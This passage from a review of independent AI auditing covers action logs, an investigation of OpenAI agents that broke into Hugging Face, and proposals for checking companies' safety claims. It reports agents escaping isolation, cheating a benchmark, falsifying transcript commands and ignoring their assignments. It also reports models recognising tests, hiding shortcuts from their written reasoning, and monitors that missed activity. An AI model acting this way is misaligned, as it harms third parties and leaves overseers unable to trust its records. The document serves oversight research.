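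The 6.5% figure is less certain than the o3 result because nobody has an independent record of when the model recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues' findings also suggest that a tool may detect the idea of a test without showing that it affected the answer. Steering can test whether it did, but honesty steering misled the agent in *AuditBench*, so testers should check that any new misbehaviour isn't just a side effect of the steering.

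Apollo wants testers to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. Its figures don't fully support that assumption, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. Its most persuasive proposal is that outside testers should get the same kind of access a developer's own tests relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. If a company suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, it has little basis for claiming that outside tests are just as reliable without that step.

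### How academics can do this work

Academics can already use all five methods on open-weight models. The main obstacle is the models' size. Each weight usually takes up two bytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes, or at least two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and needs at least 11 H100s, not counting the memory the experiment uses.

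Partly for this reason, academics have often studied weak models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) reviewed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, about 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Better open-weight models were available for much of that time.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that tries to close this gap. It keeps large models running and lets many people experiment on them at once, instead of giving each researcher a set of processors. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The US National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists it among the projects using national AI research resources.

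A researcher registers for a free key and writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a software package called NNsight. NNsight turns the code into instructions, such as "save the activations at layer 16" or "replace these three numbers". NDIF carries them out at the right points while the model runs and sends back only the results the researcher asked to save. In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues increased three values inside a Llama model, which made it complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can also calculate gradients or train small additions to a model. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1 among the available models.

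Not every shared service is suitable for white-box work. Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) describes a US national laboratory's new service for running open-weight and scientific models without commercial cloud providers. The service could save academics a lot of money on black-box tests. For white-box work, they would also need it to return activations and accept changes to them, because an ordinary API hides a model's internals even when its weights are public.

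Academics can test a new tool without planting behaviours themselves. Sheshadri, Zhong, Taylor and Che and their colleagues have all released models with known secrets or suppressed knowledge, and some versions of the *AuditBench* models are small enough to run on a single H100. Finding behaviour that nobody planted is also cheap. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost $1 to $2 each. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 ways to improve on their best method, which took about 25 hours and cost around $600. The agent found only small gains, but a university could afford many such attempts.

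Companies are doing some of this research too. Anthropic's staff and fellows wrote most of *AuditBench* and all of Karvonen and colleagues' paper, both of which report disappointing results for tools that Anthropic uses. That weakens the claim that companies won't publish unfavorable results about their methods, although these results reflect badly on a research technique more than on a product. Academics can still replicate such work independently, especially when a developer claims that a particular tool shows its model is safe.

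### Do the results apply to closed models?

Some findings from open-weight models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were inputs found by gradient search on open-weight models. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows that researchers can use probes and steering on a frontier model, although outsiders without the same access can't check the results.

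The success rates are much less likely to carry over. In *AuditBench*, training the same original model differently was enough to turn a helpful tool into a harmful one, and closed models differ from Llama in training, size and architecture. Most of the experiments also relied on behaviours planted by a short round of fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. A fault that developed gradually over months of training might be harder to see. On the other hand, researchers in the auditing games trained models to resist discovery, and an accidental fault might not be hidden so well.

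Probes and sparse autoencoders trained on one model don't transfer to another. The thousandth number in one model's activations has no fixed relation to the thousandth in another's, so a tester has to train new tools on each model. Academics can reuse the procedure, including the labelled examples, the checks for false alarms and a list of the ways the tool has failed before. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents services like NDIF as a middle way between open and closed models, in which researchers study and alter a model's internals without taking possession of it. A developer could offer testers a similar service for a closed model.

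With that access, testers should first measure how well their tools work on the model in question. They could plant a few faults in a copy of it, including some that the copy does not disclose when questioned, and have colleagues audit the copy without being told what the faults are. If a tool misses those faults, finding nothing in the real model is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The share of planted faults a tool finds gives its success rate for that model, though this may overstate how well it finds faults nobody planted.

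## Can outsiders establish what AI agents have done?

White-box tests can show what a model is able or inclined to do. Once an agent has deleted a file or emailed a stranger, people also need to know exactly what it did, whether anyone had allowed it and what caused the action. Action auditing is an attempt to answer these questions from records.

The phrase isn't a settled term. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the process auditing, and uses "auditability" for a system's ability to supply good enough evidence for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions as well as its actions. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on software design, describes an "action audit trail" that includes why the agent acted. Whether the definition includes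 reasons matters because an auditor can often check an action against someone else's records, but has no independent record of the agent's reasoning.

An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. decide what the records must contain;
2. secure them against alteration;
3. reconstruct the order of events;
4. compare those events with what the agent was authorised to do;
5. work out what caused any breach.

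### What to record

An action can be any separate step an agent takes, such as calling a tool, asking for approval, handing a task to another agent or changing a database. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses roughly this definition and argues that harm comes from sequences of actions. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer files and send emails could leak data by emailing what it read.

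Gaps in the sequence can therefore mislead an auditor. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email is blocked by a policy check. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log leaves out the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy. A log that records a database query but omits its wording is not much more useful than one that leaves out a step.

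Each entry also needs three identifiers. An agent identifier should give the software, its version and the particular run, since thousands of copies of one model may be working at once. An account name alone isn't enough if a person can log in to the same account, because it wouldn't show which of them acted. A second identifier should name the person the agent is acting for. A third, the correlation identifier, is a reference number that links entries about the same action in different logs.

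### Protecting the record

A tamper-evident log reveals later changes to its entries. Many use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes slightly. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outside party should hold a recent fingerprint for comparison. A digital signature also proves who vouched for the entries.

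These protections add little delay. Nian and colleagues report on software that checked every tool call before it ran and kept a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

But a hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software caught none, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. An auditor therefore needs at least one record that neither the agent nor the team running it can write to. A mail server or the organisation affected by the agent's actions could keep such a record. Hugging Face's forensics team, for instance, reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions after OpenAI's agents broke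 in.

### Comparing actions with permissions

In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. That claim is too vague to check, so the auditor and the firm first agree on a narrower one, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a named policy. The policy requires a grant, a signed permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A person has to approve the grant before the email goes out. The agent, the server that issues grants and the mail gateway each keep a log.

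| Email | What the logs show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant beforehand | Complied |
| Second | The user confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no matching grant | Violated the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
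| Fourth | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log doesn't mention it and a person may have used the account | Undecidable |

The second email is enough to disprove the claim. To confirm it, the auditor would have to match every delivery to a grant and know that no email could bypass the gateway. Showing that an agent broke a rule once is much easier than showing that it never did. The "undecidable" verdict is also important, because counting a lost log as a violation could be unfair, but counting it as compliance would reward firms for losing logs.

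The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A firm could meet the logging requirement with logs that are of little use to an auditor.

### How much an auditor has to read

Suppose that one transcript in 1,000 shows misconduct. The chance of seeing none in n random transcripts is 0.999ⁿ, so for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, an auditor needs

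n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995,

or about 3,000 transcripts. If the auditor recognises only half of the misconduct, the number doubles. And after 3,000 clean transcripts the true rate could still be close to one in 1,000, which would mean nearly 1,000 bad transcripts in a million.

Automated detectors can read everything, but they run into the same problem with rare events as the probes that look for lies. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 actions are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones:

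- correct flags: 0.9 × 100 = 90;
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999.

The detector would raise 10,089 flags, of which fewer than 1% would be correct. At five minutes each, a person would need about 840 hours to check them. A second detector with the same accuracy could cut the list to about 181 flags, 81 of them correct, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently, which they probably wouldn't if both were built on the same language model.

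The 1% in this example is realistic. The software that Nian and colleagues describe wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. It blocked all 48 test attacks, but a system that misses 3% of attacks would block all 48 by chance about 23% of the time.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

The fullest public example of action auditing is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them on a benchmark of hacking tasks. To investigate, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts this as an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access. METR took no payment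 but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the benchmark itself contributed.

The agents had left messages for one another on an improvised message board. OpenAI gave the investigators the board's contents and, at first, about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts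 held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300, allowing for overlap with the earlier transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is plausible, but one unidentified author in a sample of 100 messages is also consistent with a figure of about 95%. The test couldn't detect agents that had communicated only elsewhere.

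The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, and they estimated the other times from those. To check the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work on cheating the benchmark, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that originated with it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. The investigators searched all the transcripts for attempts to warn a human and found none, though between three and six agents had briefly considered it.

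The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' motives. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark was scored. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check.

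This mistaken belief gave the agents a reason to falsify the records that the investigators later relied on. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases. Some activity was also missing from the transcripts, and METR thinks it saw a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The board's contents may also have been incomplete, because OpenAI copied them only after agents had gained administrator access to a system that hosted it.

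These records were weak by Zhao's standard because they all came from the company under investigation and the agents could alter some of them. Having two partly separate records was still very valuable, since the investigators discovered how much was missing from the first transcripts only by comparing them with the message board.

### Who checks the AI analysts?

Most of the transcripts were very long, many running to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words and take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. METR therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis.

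These agents wrote more than 1,000 pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to accept the analyzing agents' conclusions.

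Sol was also an awkward choice because it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR accepts that its method would not have been robust to deceptive analysts, though it saw no specific case of lying. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings, one commenter asked whether METR could have used another company's model, or an open-weight model whose internals researchers could study. Either would have reduced the risk that the analysts and the agents shared biases. METR doesn't say in its published account whether OpenAI would have allowed this.

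### What the investigation could not explain

METR could say a good deal about what prompted the agents to cheat. The agents had impossible tasks, a way to communicate and, in some cases, enough computing budget to work for days. METR could say much less about why OpenAI had ended up with a model that responded in this way, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the investigators couldn't test the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The agreement also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

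OpenAI published its own 37-page technical account on the same day, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI said complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. This may well be the most important part of the explanation, but METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publishing and had no mandate to check it. METR had already called for developers to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

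METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that concern about developers no longer inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions. The findings were still embarrassing for OpenAI, and METR was open about the limits, so one LessWrong commenter's argument that nobody should call such an investigation independent seems too harsh. The restricted scope is a bigger problem than the redactions, because a regulator deciding whether the incident could happen again would need answers to the excluded questions.

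### Written reasoning as evidence

METR's conclusions about motive depend heavily on the reasoning that the agents wrote down, and such reasoning can be incomplete. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reports that during one training run it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who saw only the reasoning could have mistaken this for better behaviour. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

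Even at the lower rate, the model left some shortcuts out of its reasoning. The figures describe one of Google's training runs, so they don't measure how often OpenAI's agents left out their motives. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, and a search of the transcripts found no agent that planned to falsify its written reasoning. An auditor should still treat an admission in the reasoning as much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

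Experiments can test a stated motive. In the Hugging Face case, researchers could have rerun some of the agents in a sealed environment and told them that no scorer would read their transcripts. If the agents had then stopped falsifying commands, this would have been good evidence that they did it to fool the scorer. METR could not run such an experiment on the main model because it had been deactivated.

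### Comprehension audits

A log can show that a person approved an agent's work, but not that the person understood it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want auditors to test that understanding directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues fear that staff increasingly approve work they can't explain.

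Under their October 2026 proposal, auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study it in detail. They would then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice and question them for perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the design, code and results, at least one person would have to give an adequate explanation. Nobody would have to explain the model's internal workings better than the field as a whole can.

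The auditors would issue a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and staff could appeal. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until staff had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for transcripts. If staff would fail on a quarter of projects, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. When failures are rare, auditors would therefore have to target suspicious projects.

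Staff might cram for the meeting, auditors might go easy on a company they depend on, and managers might blame individuals for a failure. Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, a board that oversees the auditors and a ban on retaliation to prevent these problems. These audits can't replace audits of agents' actions, because a team could understand its code perfectly and still not know that an agent had misbehaved while writing it. Nobody has tried audits of understanding at a frontier developer, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading criteria are immature. They suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure wouldn't stop development.

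Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining reviewer attention in more than 2,000 public GitHub repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per 1,000 lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor began submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments, that growth alone would have cut the rate to roughly 35% of its earlier level. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but have far more code to read, which is still a reason to worry about how well they understand it.

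Academics may be well suited to running comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. They could try the method first on their own research groups, many of which now use AI to write code.

### What academics could build without company logs

Academic groups have produced some useful tools, though few cover a whole audit. AGrail (2025) and AgentSpec (2026) check an agent's actions against rules while it runs, but according to Nian and colleagues, neither keeps a lasting audit record. Their review found no earlier work that met all the conditions for a sound audit, and the most neglected conditions were records of complete runs and protection against tampering.

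Implicit execution tracing (2026) addresses the problem of missing logs by putting a hidden statistical signal into the text each agent writes. An auditor with the key can later use the signal to work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a test with all agent names removed, it correctly identified agents only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. It works only if the agents' operator builds in the signal beforehand.

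CatchBench (2026), a benchmark by Zhao and others, compares what auditors can detect before, during and after an agent's run. One part uses 1,187 agent configurations to test whether a method can spot agents with more permissions than they need. A set of five rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. On one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order in which items were declared got a perfect score, which reflects how the data were made more than the rule's ability to detect excessive permissions.

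A more ambitious project would test the auditors. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a set of complete records, then deleting fields or whole logs and checking whether auditors still reach the right verdict, which may be "undecidable". Nobody has reported running this test. Researchers could get the complete records by running open-weight agents on a university's private network.

The same test bed could measure the reliability of AI analysts, one of the main weaknesses of METR's investigation. Researchers could hide 100 incidents of varying subtlety in several thousand transcripts and count how many each model finds. They could also check whether a model judges copies of itself more leniently than it judges other models. The results would help anyone who has to investigate a large incident in a few days.

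Universities also use agents, for research and perhaps for administration. The universities control the mail servers and permissions the agents use, so they could try a full audit on real work, subject to the privacy rights of the people in the records. The agents' written reasoning might be unavailable, since companies don't always release it in full.

Academics couldn't learn from any of this how often agents misbehave inside OpenAI or Anthropic, or whether a company's account of an incident is complete. They would also need training records and earlier model versions to trace misconduct to its causes in training. METR didn't get those even while working in OpenAI's offices.

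## Can outsiders check a company's safety practices and claims?

Even a complete record of an agent's actions wouldn't show whether its developer had taken sensible precautions. Suppose two companies use the same model to write their code. The first keeps the model away from other models' weights, and its staff investigate every alarm from the monitoring software. The second lets the model start training runs and leaves the alarms unread for weeks. Testing the model alone would produce the same result for both companies, although the second is taking a much greater risk.

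Several accidents in 2026 had causes of this kind. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' internal activity. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on the hacking tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face. An accurate coverage figure can still leave out the most important activity. Anthropic misconfigured some of its own hacking tests, and models that should have been isolated reached the internet and got into the systems of three other organisations.

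Tests of finished models are also becoming harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes how Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of Astra's samples included remarks about being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

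Besides studying the model itself, outsiders have four main ways to check a company's safety practices and claims. These range from scoring its published policies, which requires no access, to working inside the company, which requires the most.

### Scoring published policies

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

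By these criteria, a company should first state its risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It should then link measurable signs of danger to measurable safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model scores above a certain level on a test of cyberattack skills, its filters will block at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. It should explain why that figure keeps the risk within its tolerance, and commit to stopping development or deployment if the filters fall short.

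Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

peer ceiling = Σ (weight of criterion × highest score on it).

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
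| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is useful because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. But it is probably a little too high, because picking the best of twelve scores favours those raised by chance, as it did on Arena.

Many of the commitments were too vague to check. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how it would measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clearly justifying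 the change.

Vague wording matters more now that laws refer to these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and annual audits in Illinois will also check whether companies comply with theirs. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate", nobody can show that it broke the promise. These laws may therefore give companies a reason to promise less.

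Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve judgement and reflect whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. A company may also do more or less than it commits to in its framework. One of the scorers, Siméon Campos, was the first author of the risk-management model that the criteria are based on, so a company with a different approach could lose marks without being careless. The scores date from 2025, and Anthropic had issued a new version of its policy by April 2026.

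### Asking for evidence that others can check

Companies also make claims about results, such as that a model falls below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, should demand better evidence for such claims. The four authors, all at Oxford, criticize an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

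Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the disclosure for Claude Mythos Preview the most cooperative they can find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important parts of its risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that its safety claims relied on.

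The proposed standard would apply to only two kinds of papers. The first kind makes a safety claim about a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is a description, but it becomes a safety claim if it appears in the abstract or conclusion as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. The second kind tests a model of any size for dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking or helping with biological weapons, regardless of the result.

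Authors would list every safety claim in a "claim inventory". For each claim, they would state the model version they tested, the test environment, the safeguards and tools in use, and the remaining uncertainty. They would also choose one of three levels of disclosure, and reviewers could challenge the choice.

| Disclosure | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
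| Public | Publication creates no serious added risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that others can rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Full evidence for a confidential panel; a public summary with reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

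NeurIPS could start with a five-question checklist, which would require no secure facilities. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would review confidential evidence for up to five papers. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how much evidence outsiders had seen, and organisers could reject authors who misused the confidential route.

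Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to five objections. One is that some evidence is too dangerous to publish. The controlled level allows for that, and medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already work in a similar way. Another is that the panel might leak secrets or favour companies. To reduce that risk, members would serve fixed terms, the conference would log who saw the evidence, and members would have to step aside if they had worked with the authors in the previous five years. This last rule is sensible, but it would exclude many of the people best able to judge the evidence, because the field is so small.

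Another objection is that a test may not reflect how people use a model. The authors reply that the inventory would at least make this uncertainty visible. That is true, but a repeatable test can still be a bad one, especially if the model recognises the test.

The last two objections are that companies might avoid NeurIPS or might not need it. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that a claim unfit for even confidential review deserves less trust. This reply is weaker, because companies usually justify a release in their own system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and risk reports, which don't need a conference's approval. The standard would improve the research those documents cite, but wouldn't apply to the documents themselves unless regulators asked for similar inventories.

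### Reviewing a training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes independent reviews of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) to examine how a model came to behave as it does. The main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection in a final test only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to work out how it would act elsewhere. Partway through training, one of these conditions may not yet be met. Suppose a model writes about deceiving its developers in 1% of tests early in training, 12% in the middle and 1% at the end. Training may have removed the tendency or only taught the model to stop writing about it. A tester who saw only the last figure wouldn't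 know that the rate had ever been higher.

The simplest review, a **checkpoint evaluation**, would test checkpoints from different stages of training. The evaluator could send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or query the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd results. Some evidence suggests that the middle of a training run is worth examining. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 went from writing about being tested in 2% of cases to more than 20% during one stage of reinforcement learning.

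In a **data inspection**, the evaluator would look for the cause by examining the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement-learning tasks and their scoring programs, and the model's recorded attempts at those tasks. The developer can probably fix the problem if one faulty dataset taught the model to deceive, but it is much harder to remove if hundreds of tasks each reward deception slightly. Apollo suspects that company staff, who work under pressure, will tend to favour the explanation with the easier fix.

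Developers make mistakes that such an inspection could reveal. Anthropic has reported that a technical error let rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Like Google's accidental penalty, this error could have made the model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. A tester with access to only the final model would have had little chance of discovering it.

A **process review** would cover the developer's decisions, with staff recording what they noticed during training and how they responded. For instance, they might see alarming reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Even if each correction is sensible, enough of them may teach the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, much as if the developer had trained it to do so directly. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how many such corrections are too many.

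Reviews of training wouldn't have to delay a release, because evaluators could work while training continued. Apollo also acknowledges why developers might not want them. A developer's own staff know the system better than any outsider, and they already give plenty of attention to faults that make a model less useful. The reviews would be most useful for faults that don't hurt the product, and developers have less reason to pay to find those.

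The case for these reviews is still mostly theoretical. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it says no clear example has yet emerged outside experiments. It also plans to carry out such reviews itself. Sending tests to a developer is easy enough to be worth trying now, but the developer would control which checkpoints it tested and which results it returned, so outsiders would have to trust it more than if they had direct access.

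### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders usually work in the company's own offices, with employee-like access. Inspectors have worked on site in other industries for years. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and US law requires a federal inspector to be present when slaughterhouses process animals for human food. In March 2026, METR tried an embedded assessment at Anthropic for three weeks and found previously unknown weaknesses.

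Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle beforehand. Their September 2026 proposal focuses on risks from AI that companies use internally.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What will evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three |
| How will they gather information? | Using internal systems; talking to staff; reading documents | All three, with access equal to that of staff who do similar work |
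| How long will it last? | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When will it happen? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms will apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
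| What will the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow rights to redact |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person; a senior safety executive; the board; a government body | The executive first, then the board, with a route to government later |

A continuous presence is probably the most important recommendation, because audits go out of date so quickly. Evaluators who stay can check whether a fix worked, and a company can't prepare for them as it could for a scheduled visit. But people who share an office for a year may become friends, which makes criticism harder. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators or having their colleagues outside the company check their findings. Rotation, however, would regularly replace the people who understood the company's systems best.

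Embedded assessments also create risks and work for developers beyond providing office space. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets that have nothing to do with their work. A court could order them to hand over what they have learned, as a US court ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. The developer's staff have to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts and answer their questions, and tests of live systems could set off false alarms or interrupt work. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny may suffer embarrassment that a more secretive competitor avoids.

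Companies can reduce these costs with standard contracts, company-owned laptops and a member of staff who coordinates the visit. They can also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to far outweigh the costs, partly because accidents are expensive. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI said it had slowed model development and suffered costly delays. The argument is reasonable, but we can't tell from one accident how many an embedded team would prevent.

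A company might accept embedding more readily if it could block publication of a report. Charnock and colleagues discuss such an exit clause, under which the public would learn only that a review had taken place. The clause could be useful for a first trial. If it became permanent, the published reports would be misleading as a group, because companies would be most likely to block the least favorable ones.

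### What companies promised, and what followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their work would include checking whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments and helping to assess both its training methods and its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

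Evaluators quickly published their conditions for embedded evaluations. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked companies to use several organisations with different expertise and to let them explain where they disagreed. The signatories also said that evaluators should control what they write and have no other significant business with the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the work may achieve little if the findings don't influence development decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to concentrate on confirming or disproving the developer's specific safety claims.

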